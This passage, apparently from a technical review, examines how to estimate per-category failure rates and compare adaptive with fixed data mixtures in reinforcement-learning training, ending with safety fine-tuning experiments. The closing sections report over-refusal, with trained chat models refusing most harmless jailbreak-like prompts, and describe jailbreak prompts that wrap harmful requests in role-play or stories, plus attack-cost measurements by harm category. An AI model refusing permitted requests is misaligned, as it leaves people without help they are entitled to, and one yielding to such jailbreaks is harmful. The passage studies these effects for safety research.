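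Weighting each rollout by the inverse of its scenario's chance of selection removes the bias. In this example, 100 weighted rollouts are about as informative as 75 ordinary ones. A sampler could instead reserve part of each batch for ordinary draws, as *UI-Mate* does, and estimate failure rates from that part alone.

Judge errors shift the estimates too. If a judge catches 90 percent of unsafe rollouts and wrongly flags 6 percent of safe ones, the measured failure rate is

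$$f_{\text{measured}} = 0.90 f + 0.06 (1-f)$$

True rates of 20 and 10 percent are measured as 22.8 and 14.4 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.4, and detecting it takes about 333 independent rollouts per category, up from 196. Solving the equation for *f* recovers the true rate, but only if developers have used human labels to measure the judge's error rates in that category. If the judge flags 6 percent of safe rollouts in one category and 2 percent in another, two categories with the same true rate of 10 percent will appear 3.6 points apart, however many rollouts the sampler collects.

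### Probe rollouts

Training rollouts provide failure-rate estimates without extra rollouts, but only for the scenarios that the sampler drew. This limitation has little effect on category averages, because any scenario drawn from a category adds evidence. It is a much bigger problem for a sampler that ranks individual scenarios, since hundreds of steps may pass before it draws the same scenario again from a large pool.

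Probing the current agent before each step solves this but takes a lot of computation. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of tracking success rates on 150,000 mathematics problems. The reference was each problem's success rate over eight fresh rollouts. The table gives the results over a full training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with computing time in hours on one A100 chip.

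| Source of the estimate | Average error | Correlation with the reference | Extra A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes before every step | 5.5 points | 0.97 | 45.3 |
| Probes once, before training | 13.5 points | 0.52 | 29.6 |
| A separate model trained to predict success (PCL) | 35.6 points | 0.28 | 7.4 |
| Each problem's own reward history (MoPPS) | 21.4 points | 0.75 | not reported |
| History shared between similar problems (Liu and colleagues) | 18.3 points | 0.84 | 0.12 |

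A single round of probes can take much less compute on a smaller dataset. *sGPO* (2026) samples eight answers per question from the starting model and puts the compute at about one GPU-hour for its whole dataset. But estimates made before training become outdated as the model improves, which is why the correlation for one-off probes is so low in the table.

Probes can also use up the rollouts they are meant to save. In *FADE*, Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) gave every method 1.44 million rollouts, including probes. With the weak Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model, GVM, which divides rollouts according to probe results, averaged 12.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, below the 12.9 percent of plain GRPO. Duncun and colleagues attribute this to the rollouts used to probe a model that fails most of the probes. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GVM scored 42.7 percent against 37.0 for GRPO, so the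 benefit of probing outweighed the rollouts it used.

### Oversampling and discarding

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates groups of rollouts for more prompts than it needs and discards the groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. This step is called dynamic sampling, and DAPO makes no separate estimates of failure rates. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) gives the expected number of rollouts needed to collect *B* mixed groups, those with differing rewards, as *Bk*/Φ, where *k* is the group size and Φ is the chance that a group is mixed.

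The number of rollouts needed for each useful group rises as a category gets close to its threshold. With groups of eight and a failure rate of 5 percent, about one group in three contains both passes and failures, so each useful group takes about 24 rollouts. At a failure rate of 1 percent, it takes about 100.

The paper proposes judging a prompt as soon as it has produced both a safe and an unsafe rollout, and giving up after a run of identical outcomes. Its proof that this saves rollouts assumes that both methods try the same number of prompts. But giving up early can mean trying more prompts, because a prompt that produces four safe rollouts in a row might have produced an unsafe one by the eighth. If every scenario has a failure rate of 5 percent, giving up after four identical outcomes reduces the number of rollouts needed to find a mixed group only from 24 to about 20. The saving is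 larger when failure rates differ widely between scenarios, because a run of safe outcomes then suggests that the agent rarely fails on that scenario.

Discarded groups still provide evidence about the failure rate. If the true rate is 5 percent, counting only the kept groups would give an estimate of about 15 percent, because every kept group contains at least one failure.

Stopping early distorts the averages in a similar way. In *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) generate responses in stages and stop once one is correct. Their method, AR3PO, generates an average of 6.95 responses for prompts with success rates below 20 percent and about 4 for those above 80 percent. If half the prompts had a success rate of 10 percent and half had 90 percent, pooling those responses would give an average of 39 percent instead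 of the true 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their reward curves are not directly comparable with those of GRPO and DAPO. A learning curve for a safety category would have the same problem.

### Predictions from reward history

Before generating any responses, other methods predict which prompts will give mixed groups. GRESO records which prompts recently produced zero-gradient groups and usually skips them, but leaves some chance of retrying them. MoPPS keeps running counts of each prompt's successes and failures and uses them to form a probability distribution over the prompt's success rate. It then draws a rate from each distribution and selects prompts whose draws are near its target, so it sometimes selects prompts whose success rates are uncertain.

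*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient and cites savings of up to 3.35 times for GRESO at equal quality. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller saving when it compared methods over the same 300 updates. Dynamic sampling generated 2.9 times as many rollouts as GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 times as many with a 7-billion-parameter model. GRESO generated 2.0 and 1.7 times as many as GRPO, or about 30 percent fewer than dynamic sampling. MoPPS used no more rollouts than GRPO. With the smaller model, average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 34.8 percent for GRPO, 35.7 for MoPPS, 35.8 for GRESO and 36.5 for dynamic sampling.

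Okonkwo and colleagues' own method, ARCUS, also predicts from history but works with the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. On this scale, *n* rollouts give an estimate with a variance of about 1/(4*n*) whatever the true rate, so the same noise formula works for easy and hard prompts. Calculated on this scale, if a single group of eight rollouts has a measured failure rate near 20 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 52 percent.

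ARCUS updates its estimates even from zero-gradient groups and corrects old estimates for the model's general improvement. It used 1.25 times as many rollouts as GRPO and 48 to 57 percent fewer than dynamic sampling. It averaged 37.6 percent with the smaller model.

*Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's success rate on each prompt from a constant that its training algorithm already learns. The algorithm trains the model to produce answers in proportion to a reward-based target, and the constant makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. The paper proves that the logarithm of this constant, suitably scaled, equals the success rate plus a term that averaged below 0.004 in its measurements. The estimate needs no extra rollouts or history, but GRPO doesn't learn this constant.

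### Estimators that share results across prompts

A prompt has no past results if the model hasn't tried it yet, and its results are out of date if the model tried it long ago. Two estimators from 2026 address both problems by using results from similar prompts to estimate each prompt's failure rate.

Liu and colleagues' estimator starts from text embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar problems close together. It links each problem to its nearest neighbours, sorts the problems into 320 clusters, and gives each cluster one shared success rate. Every batch of rollouts updates the shared rates and can move problems between clusters. For a problem with its own history, the final estimate is the average of the cluster's rate and the problem's past success rate.

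FADE, the estimator from Duncun and colleagues, separates the model's changing ability from each problem's difficulty. For problem *i* at step *t*, it models the success rate *p* as

$$\log \frac{p_{i,t}}{1-p_{i,t}} = z_i \cdot \theta_t - b_i$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> describes how much the problem draws on each of 32 skills, which FADE derives from text embeddings. The vector *θ*<sub>t</sub> is the model's current ability in those skills, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the problem's difficulty. Ability changes quickly and is updated with every batch, so the estimates for all related problems move at once. Difficulty changes slowly and builds on evidence from the whole run.

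With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, FADE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a reference of eight rollouts and took 0.06 A100-hours. Probing every step reached 0.95 but took 42.8 A100-hours. FADE's Brier score (average squared error) was 0.118, and probing's was 0.073. These scores may not be exact, because probing's is above 0.0625, the largest expected squared difference possible if the probe and the reference are independent sets of eight rollouts from the same model. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the numbers.

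Both teams held the total number of rollouts fixed and measured accuracy, so neither reports rollouts saved. FADE raised the average benchmark score under all four schedulers that Duncun and colleagues tried, by 1.8 to 2.9 points with the Qwen model. Liu and colleagues report gains in most settings. For example, replacing the estimates in GVM raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.9 to 74.7 percent.

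A sampler mainly needs to rank scenarios correctly, but deciding whether a category has closed requires an accurate failure rate. Liu and colleagues' estimator is much better at ranking problems than at estimating their rates. Its average error was 18.3 points, larger than that of one-off probes. Liu and colleagues argue that outdated history shifts the estimates for related problems in the same direction, so it has little effect on their order. But an error shared by a whole category doesn't average out. Such estimates could therefore guide sampling, but they could not establish that a failure rate is below 5 percent.

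Text similarity may also predict safety poorly. The triplets in *AgentDoG 1.5* pair a harmless task with an attacked version, which could have nearly the same embedding but a very different failure rate. FADE depends on informative embeddings. When Duncun and colleagues replaced the skill descriptions with random ones, the Brier score worsened from 0.118 to 0.158, about as bad as using no shared skills. Risk category labels might work better than text similarity, though neither team tested this.

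### Priors from another model

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) takes its initial estimates from a smaller model, so the model in training needs no rollouts before selection begins. A 3-billion-parameter model answers each problem 16 times, and its success rate counts as about four observations of the 7-billion-parameter model in training. Later rollouts from the larger model update the estimate.

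ThinkPrior's benefit comes early in training. In the first ten steps, 13.8 percent of groups were zero-gradient with ThinkPrior, compared with 37.9 percent for random selection, 41.3 percent for GRESO and 42.5 percent for MoPPS, each averaged over three runs. GRESO and MoPPS rely on training history, and there was almost none at that point. In a larger comparison with 16 runs each, the prior cut early zero-gradient groups by 55 percent relative to the same method without it. Final accuracy on MATH500 differed by 0.7 points, well within the noise.

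When Sha and colleagues combined ThinkPrior with DAPO, the number of rollouts per run fell by 10.6 percent, from 8,256 to 7,381, at the same accuracy. However, the smaller model had to generate 4,000 responses to provide the prior. If its responses take as much compute as the larger model's, avoiding 875 rollouts per run would make up for those 4,000 responses only on the fifth run over the same pool. If compute is proportional to model size, two runs are about enough.

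A wrong prior can also persist. Of the 76 problems most useful for training, 21 received a score of 0 or 100 percent from the smaller model, which put them near the bottom of the ranking. Only rollouts from the model in training can correct such a score, and a low-ranked problem may not get any for a long time. In safety training, a scenario that the smaller agent always handles safely would start at the bottom even if the larger agent often fails it.

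The evidence for all these estimators comes mainly from single-attempt mathematics problems whose answers can be checked reliably. Duncun and colleagues note that FADE assumes independent pass-or-fail rewards within a group and would need changes for multi-turn agents. Gholipour and colleagues found no comparison of such estimators on a common workload, and no test of prompt filtering on multi-turn tasks that award partial credit.

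### Counting the full cost

Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources used to first reach a target quality. For a safety category, this corresponds to time to threshold. The total should include probes, discarded groups and every judge call, since a guard model has to assess a rollout before the trainer can discard it.

If a fixed mixture closes every category in 400 steps of 256 rollouts and an adaptive sampler does so in 300, the sampler saves 25 percent of the steps. One round of 17,600 probes brings its total to 94,400 rollouts, against 102,400 for the fixed mixture, so it saves only 8 percent of the rollouts. A second round brings the sampler's total to 112,000, more than the fixed mixture uses.

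The same run can look quite different when measured in steps, rollouts or hours. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, DAPO generated three times as many responses per step as GRPO (12,288 versus 4,096), but generation took only about twice as long (about 500 seconds versus 250). One likely reason is that many responses run in parallel and each step waits for the slowest, so extra responses can use capacity that would otherwise be idle.

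Using fewer rollouts also doesn't reduce training hours proportionally, because generation takes up only part of each step. Gholipour and colleagues measured generation at 49 percent of step time on one workload and 58 percent on a version with longer reasoning. At 58 percent, halving generation time shortens a step by only 29 percent. Few papers report enough to work out this effect. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have reported figures for both the speedup and the reduction in rollouts needed for learning.

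*CuSearch* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match budgets. It trains models to answer questions with a search tool, generating 3 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, or 192 per step. It updates the model on only 96 of them, favouring those with more searches. The table compares CuSearch with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-3B with a simulated search engine.

| Method | Rollouts generated per step | Rollouts selected for the update | Average exact-match score |
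|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all rollouts | 192 | 192 | 44.5% |
| GRPO, half the prompts | 96 | 96 | 39.3% |
| Random selection | 192 | 96 | 41.9% |
| DAPO's filter | 192 | mixed groups only | 50.4% |
| CuSearch | 192 | 96 | 56.3% |

The random control generates and trains on as many rollouts as CuSearch, so the 14.4-point gap comes from which rollouts CuSearch selects. The comparison with DAPO is less conclusive. To stay within 192 rollouts, Shen and colleagues discarded uniform groups without replacing them, whereas DAPO normally oversamples to fill the batch.

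Runs with the same number of rollouts may also take different amounts of time. CuSearch's models learned to search more often, and longer rollouts take more time to generate and train on. A safety agent that learns to check before acting could likewise produce slower rollouts as its failure rate falls.

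## Controlled experiments on learning curves by category

The experiments that compare adaptive sampling with fixed mixtures and track each category test reasoning and language modelling, not agent safety. Their categories are types of puzzle, school subjects or text sources, and the models have no tools to misuse. The mechanics of shifting the mixture should carry over to safety training better than the size of any gain.

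### MT-GRPO on reasoning tasks

Ramesh and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. Their algorithm, MT-GRPO, favours tasks that are weak or failing to improve. A setting called *λ* controls how much a low reward counts relative to a lack of improvement, so a large *λ* concentrates training on whichever task is currently worst.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of puzzle at medium difficulty. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out from clues which person has which property. In ARC, it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a new case. Each task has 200 evaluation items per difficulty level, separate from the training items. The main measure is worst-task accuracy, the lowest of the three task accuracies at a given time.

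The four baselines were GRPO, DAPO, and each of these combined with SEC, an adaptive rule that favours tasks with large advantages. On their own, GRPO and DAPO draw tasks uniformly, but DAPO also discards zero-gradient groups and loosens a limit on the size of updates.

MT-GRPO reached 50 percent worst-task accuracy in half as many training steps as the baselines. Its final worst-task accuracy was 58.8 percent, compared with 52.6 for DAPO and 30.3 for GRPO. However, its steps took longer, averaging 727 seconds, compared with 659 for DAPO and about 400 for GRPO, which completed 720 steps in 80 hours. The table therefore compares the methods by hours, with *λ* at 0.2.

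| Method | Worst-task accuracy at 80 hours | Average accuracy at 80 hours | Hours to 40% on the worst task | Hours to 50% on the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 53.7% | not reached | not reached |
| DAPO | 43.2% | 59.4% | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| MT-GRPO | 53.6% | 60.6% | 17.6 | 38.6 |

With three tasks, MT-GRPO helped the weakest task without lowering the average. In a second experiment with nine tasks, the three puzzles at three difficulty levels each, every increase in *λ* that helped the worst task also lowered average accuracy. At *λ* = 1.2, MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 46.3 percent, 16 points above GRPO's and 6 above DAPO's. At small values of *λ*, MT-GRPO did better than DAPO on hard puzzles and worse on easy ones. Training on the puzzle types one after another reached at most 41.1 percent on the worst task, because the model lost some of its skill at earlier puzzles.

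A third experiment trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, ARC and science questions. MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 37.6 percent at *λ* = 0.2 and 33.1 percent at *λ* = 0.05, compared with 25.0 for DAPO and 15.0 for GRPO. The larger *λ* again reduced average accuracy somewhat. MT-GRPO reached 25 percent in about 5.5 hours and DAPO in about 13.3. Using DAPO's final score as the threshold tends to exaggerate the speed-up, however, because a curve that is levelling off gains its last few points slowly.

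Ramesh and colleagues limit their claims to tasks in the training mixture and leave other tasks to future work. The evaluation puzzles are new, but they come from the same generators as the training puzzles. It is unclear how often the model saw each training puzzle, because the paper gives the size of the training set as 10,000 puzzles per level in one place and 1,000 in another. If the batch size counts prompts, the first experiment used about 23,000 prompts. The model would then have seen each puzzle less than once on average with 10,000 puzzles per level, or about eight times with 1,000.

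### Assigned and realized shares

When Ramesh and colleagues added only adaptive weights to GRPO, worst-task accuracy in the first experiment rose from 30.3 to 41.9 percent, but average accuracy fell from 52.0 to 43.9 percent. With these weights, ARC made up about 80 percent of the draws but only about 45 percent of the useful groups, those with a nonzero gradient.

If category *k* receives a share *z*<sub>k</sub> of the draws and a fraction *u*<sub>k</sub> of its groups are useful, its realized share is

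$$r_k = \frac{z_k u_k}{\sum_j z_j u_j}$$

Suppose a weak category receives half the rollouts, and 20 percent of its groups are useful, compared with 80 percent elsewhere. It contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 useful groups for every group drawn, while the other categories contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the weak category supplies only a fifth of the signal. To supply half, it would need 80 percent of the draws.

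By the same formula, the ARC figures imply that its groups were only about a fifth as likely to be useful as those from the other two tasks. This suggests that average accuracy fell because Countdown and Zebra together received only the remaining 20 percent of the draws, and many of the draws shifted from them to ARC produced no gradient.

MT-GRPO therefore applies its weights to useful groups. Its sampler first sets a target number of useful groups for each task. It then generates three times as many groups as the batch needs, drawing extra from tasks that produce many zero-gradient groups. After discarding those groups, it generates more for any task still below its target, in up to ten further rounds. In a version that discarded and replaced groups but did not enforce the shares, ARC had an average weight of 63 percent and a realized share of 36 percent. With the shares enforced, both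 were 43 percent, and accuracy on ARC rose from 62.4 to 64.8 percent.

The ablation, which removed one component at a time, allows a direct comparison of fixed and adaptive shares. The figures are worst-task accuracies in the first experiment.

| | Fixed uniform shares | Adaptive shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares applied to draws | 30.3% | 41.9% |
| Shares applied to useful groups | 54.6% | 58.8% |

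Adaptive weighting adds 11.6 points in the first row but only 4.2 in the second. MT-GRPO beats GRPO by 28.5 points, and a fixed uniform mixture applied to useful groups achieves about 24 of those points, so most of the improvement doesn't require changing the mixture during training. The fixed mixture also beats DAPO on average accuracy, by 68.9 to 65.2 percent.

The remaining 4.2 points are uncertain. With 200 items and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. Ramesh and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Their two figures for GRPO in this experiment, 30.3 and 34.5 percent, also differ by 4.2 points. They did not test a tuned fixed mixture, which might have closed the gap.

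### Gains in one category and losses in another

The average score can rise even when the score in one category falls sharply. *PAC* compares random sampling with three adaptive methods on a mixture of mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. One of these methods, SEC, is the advantage-based rule that Ramesh and colleagues used as a baseline. Another, DUMP, works similarly but adds a bonus for tasks it has rarely sampled. The table gives final scores for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three seeds.

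| Method | MATH500 | AMC22–23 (mathematics) | Programming | Logic | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.0% | 43.5% |
| SEC | 53.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% | 85.1% | 47.2% |
| DUMP | 74.5% | 28.8% | 20.8% | 87.3% | 48.7% |
| PAC | 73.4% | 44.2% | 21.8% | 88.8% | 51.7% |

The overall average gives mathematics, programming and logic equal weight, and its mathematics score includes a third test, AIME24. SEC beats random sampling on this average despite losing 19 points on MATH500; it gained 21 on logic. DUMP kept its score on MATH500 but lost 20 points on AMC22–23. Even PAC's 8.2-point gain comes almost entirely from logic. Its average over the three mathematics tests was 44.6 percent, against 45.0 for random sampling, and its programming score was nearly the same.

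Without its measure of reward gains, PAC kept drawing logic puzzles after their rewards had levelled off. The full version scored 9.5 percent higher on average.

Sampling by learning progress can backfire, however, when the weakest task improves slowly. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) found this in simulated robotics. Two sampling rules solved a difficult humanoid task by giving it 25 to 35 percent of the samples. Because the task's learning curve was nearly flat, a rule based purely on learning progress gave it at most 17 percent and learned it more slowly than uniform sampling did. The paper's own method, which favours the worst tasks, raised the worst-task return. PAC's rule is milder than the pure progress rule, since a task with a flat curve keeps the priority that its advantages alone would give it.

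### New problems for weak categories

A sampler can give a weak category more practice only with problems already in the pool. To get around this limit, *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write new mathematics problems for weak subjects.

The team first trained each model on an existing set of problems. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, the set was 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, in subjects such as algebra and geometry. A problem counted as a failure if the model's accuracy on it never reached 50 percent and was falling over time. The team then divided a budget of 40,000 new problems among the subjects in proportion to their failure rates. One model wrote the problems by recombining concepts from the failures, and another supplied the answers. The team kept problems of intermediate difficulty, such as those the model being trained solved 25 to 75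 percent of the time. It then continued training on the old and new problems together.

The baseline continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. Across eight benchmarks, the new problems raised the average score from 46.7 to 56.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7 to 68.4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 2.5 points.

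Some of these gains depend on very small tests. Two of the eight benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 questions each, and the benchmark averages use a single attempt per question. On the 2025 exam, the largest model's single-attempt score rose from 6.7 to 40.0 percent, but its average over 32 attempts rose only from 24.6 to 31.8 percent. Using the 32-attempt averages for AIME reduces the overall gains to about 8.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.3 points for the largest.

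The results by subject are more relevant to weak categories. Liang and colleagues returned to the training problems that the 7-billion-parameter model had consistently failed. With the new problems, the model solved up to 20 percent more of these in intermediate algebra than it did with continued training on the original set, and about 5 percent more in geometry and precalculus. It saw each original problem only about a quarter as often as in the baseline, so repetition cannot explain the improvement.

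The main comparison changes two things at once, though, because the baseline received no new problems. The gain could have come from adding 40,000 problems of suitable difficulty, whatever their subject. A further experiment partly addresses this by comparing 40,000 problems drawn at random from an existing collection with 40,000 chosen from it for their similarity to the model's failures, with more for weaker subjects. The targeted problems led to higher scores. The model soon mastered the random ones, which then produced zero-gradient groups.

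But problems that resemble failures are also harder than random ones. Testing the effect of the subject shares alone would require a control group with equally hard problems divided evenly between subjects. The team also set the shares only once, after the first stage, so in this respect SwS is more like a fixed mixture tuned to measured failure rates than a sampler that keeps adapting.

### Tests that favour fixed mixtures

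The advantage of adaptive shares becomes hard to detect when experiments use more seeds, which set the random choices in a run, such as prompt order. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 prompts, divided equally between mathematics, logic and science. It compared three adaptive rules with fixed equal shares, using the same 12 seeds for each. It averaged scores over 12 benchmarks, weighting each domain equally.

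| Adaptive rule | What it favours | Difference from fixed shares | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | Domains with low rewards | +0.45 points | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| DUMP | Domains with large advantages or few samples | +0.61 points | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| TSCL | Domains whose rewards are changing fastest | +0.16 points | −0.61 to 0.93 |

All three intervals include zero. GRPO raised the score by 7.76 points over the untrained model, so the model had room to improve. The fixed-share control in this comparison scored 49.00 percent, while a separate set of 12 runs with the same equal shares scored 49.77 percent. That difference is larger than any of the adaptive gains. With Llama-3.1-8B, the three adaptive rules scored 0.4 to 1.8 points below fixed shares.

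The reward-gap rule is the closest to failure-based sampling. Its average benchmark scores are 1.8 points higher in logic and 0.6 higher in science than with fixed shares, but 1.0 lower in mathematics. This looks like a small version of the trade-off in PAC's results, although confirming it would require intervals for each domain.

The rule also shifts sampling only mildly. With rewards between 0 and 1, it matches the soft worst-category formula at *η* = 1. If one domain's average reward trails the other two by 0.4, its share rises only from 33 to 43 percent, and even the largest possible gap, 1, would raise it only to 58 percent. The rule sets shares of draws, not of useful groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mild shifts add little to the final score, but weaker evidence about a sampler like MT-GRPO's.

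Final scores also cannot show whether an adaptive rule reached the same level sooner. *DataFlex-RL* does not claim that the methods are equivalent, and it leaves open possible gains with longer training or other settings.

Schedules that developers set in advance also provide evidence against shifting shares. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared uniform mixing with easy-to-hard schedules on logical reasoning, using the same training budget. Uniform mixing beat a three-stage schedule, which beat a six-stage one. The paper's explanation is that each change of stage makes the model forget some earlier material and use part of the budget to adjust. An adaptive sampler that moves most of its training from one category to another could cause the same problems.

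Changes that respond to the model's progress may work better. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a word task, starting with three-letter words. The words became longer whenever its performance exceeded 70 percent over 20 training steps. It learned faster and reached a higher final reward than a model trained on all lengths from the start. But this experiment covers only one task, and its rule made the task harder after success, whereas a failure-based sampler returns to what the model gets wrong.

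### Mixtures for language-model pretraining

The same question arises in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text from sources such as books, websites and code. DoReMi first trains a reference model on equal shares of each source. It then trains a second model, increasing the shares of sources on which that model lags furthest behind the reference. The final model trains on a fixed mixture, which is the average of those shares. Online data mixing (ODM) instead changes the shares during the main run. It treats the choice of source as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns by trial which options give the highest reward, and it counts a high loss as a high reward.

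In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several data-mixing methods with stratified sampling, which gives every source an equal share. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. No existing method beat stratified sampling on all six. DoReMi beat it on three, but on another its perplexity was 6.9 points higher than stratified sampling's 41.6.

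The paper's own adaptive method, Aioli, beat stratified sampling on all six, but by an average of only 0.27 points. Aioli estimates how training on each source affects the loss on every other source. DoReMi's update rule leaves out these cross-effects, as does a safety sampler that sets each category's share from its own failure rate.

The best of ten fixed mixtures beat Aioli on four of the six combinations, but finding it took ten extra training runs, one for each mixture. When the search could use only half a run's worth of extra training, the resulting mixtures were worse, and adjusting them with Aioli during the main run improved 28 of 30 results. Both findings fit the earlier toy model.

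Later results are mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) compared DoReMi and ODM with a fixed mixture that kept the sources' natural proportions. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.45 points higher with DoReMi and 0.79 points higher with ODM than with the fixed mixture. However, the fixed-mixture score was 25.17 percent, about what guessing would give. ODM also made the model's perplexity slightly worse.

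*RegMix-D* (2026) changes the mixture several times during training. All 26 of its configurations beat the fixed mixture from RegMix, the method it extends, but the comparisons share one baseline score, so they are not independent. *MergeMix* (2026) recalculated its mixture halfway through a later stage of training and concluded that the best mixture is stable enough to keep unchanged. A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, still counts uniform and proportional mixtures as strong baselines and notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate new methods.

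Every passage of pretraining text provides some gradient, whereas GRPO can produce zero-gradient groups. Dividing pretraining text equally among categories therefore comes closer to dividing the training signal equally than dividing rollouts equally does.

### Measures for comparing learning curves

Time to threshold can favour either method, depending on the threshold. Suppose a weak safety category starts with a failure rate of 50 percent. Under adaptive sampling, the rate falls steadily to 10 percent by step 100 and then stays there. Under a fixed mixture, it falls steadily to 4 percent by step 400.

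| Measure | Adaptive sampling | Fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a 20% failure rate | 75 | 261 |
| Steps to a 5% failure rate | not reached by step 400 | 391 |
| Average failure rate over 400 steps | 15% | 27% |
| Failure rate at step 400 | 10% | 4% |

The curves cross at about step 348. The average failure rate over the run, which is the area under the curve divided by the number of steps, uses the whole curve and doesn't depend on a threshold, but it rewards early progress even if the category never closes. Failures in simulated training harm nobody, so the final rate and the time to reach a strict threshold matter more for safety.

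Real learning curves can cross too. *SwS* compares new problems of different difficulty over 200 training steps. The easiest problems gave the best scores at first, but those scores then stopped rising, while harder problems produced slower, longer-lasting gains. Ending the comparison early would have favored the easy problems.

The comparison must include runs that never reach the threshold. Suppose one method closes a category after 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 steps in five runs. Another closes it after 90 and 100 steps in two runs but fails within 400 steps in the other three. Averaging only the successful runs gives 140 steps for the first method and 95 for the second, which makes the less reliable method look faster. With all five runs included, the medians are 140 steps for the first and more than 400 for the second. A plot of the share of runs that have closed the category by each step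 shows both speed and reliability.

Noise can make a curve cross a threshold too early. A model with a true accuracy of 45 percent will still score at least 50 percent on a test of 200 new items about 9 percent of the time. Over ten such tests, the chance of at least one false crossing is about 60 percent. Requiring the category to stay past the threshold for several evaluations reduces this problem, while choosing each run's best checkpoint makes it worse. Ramesh and colleagues chose the best checkpoints in an additional experiment on science questions, because several baselines peaked and then declined. Their learning curves show the decline, which would not be visible from the best scores alone.

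A worst-category curve has the same selection bias as a sampler's noisy estimates. If three categories each have a true accuracy of 60 percent and 200 test items, the lowest score will be about 57 percent on average, and with nine categories it will be about 55 percent. The worst category can also change from one evaluation to the next, so a smooth worst-category curve may join pieces of several categories' curves. Plotting every category separately avoids this and also shows losses in the strong categories.

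Variation between runs adds to the noise from the test items. In *DataFlex-RL*, a method that trains only on the responses with the largest advantages ranked first with three seeds but fell below the baseline with 12. The spread of differences between the reward-gap rule and fixed shares implies an interval of about ±2.1 points with three seeds, compared with ±0.5 with 12. Those intervals are for an average over 12 benchmarks, and a curve for one safety category would probably be noisier because it would depend on far fewer test items.

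## Controlled experiments that train on failing safety cases

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a tool-using agent on safety scenarios, samples more from categories it has recently failed, and plots a learning curve for each category. Some of the nearest experiments choose hard safety cases only once, before training. One updates its sampling during reinforcement learning, but it trains a simulated car. Another trains agents on their own failures but has no control group trained on randomly chosen cases.

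Some categories stay weak after ordinary safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety, and measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. The training substantially increased the computation needed for harassment and misinformation, but had little or no effect in several other categories. In the trained model, attacks about harassment and bullying took roughly five times as much computation as attacks about cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion. The paper suggests that uneven training data is the cause, since safety datasets can hold over three times as many examples of some harms as of others. If that is right, changing each category's share of the data should help, but this comparison did not vary those shares.

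### Choosing the hardest prompts before training

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) provide the cleanest comparison of hard and random safety cases in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They had two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each answer 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times. These prompts wrap a harmful request in role-play or a hypothetical story. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. This took 320,000 rollouts per model before any training, about three times the total for the longest *AgentDoG 1.5* run.

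Each model's eligible pool contained the prompts it failed on sometimes but not always. The 8B model's pool had 2,388 prompts, which excluded 2,607 it never failed on and 5 it always failed on. The 3B model's pool had 2,488. Gupta and colleagues paired each eligible prompt with one of the model's own safe answers and used the same pairs in all runs. They trained one copy of the model on the pool from hardest to easiest and another in random order. They compared the copies halfway through the pool, when the first had trained on the hardest half and the second on a random half. For the 8B model, each half had 1,194 prompts.

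In a second pair of runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The table gives results on held-out test prompts.

| Model and training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
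| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half plus harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
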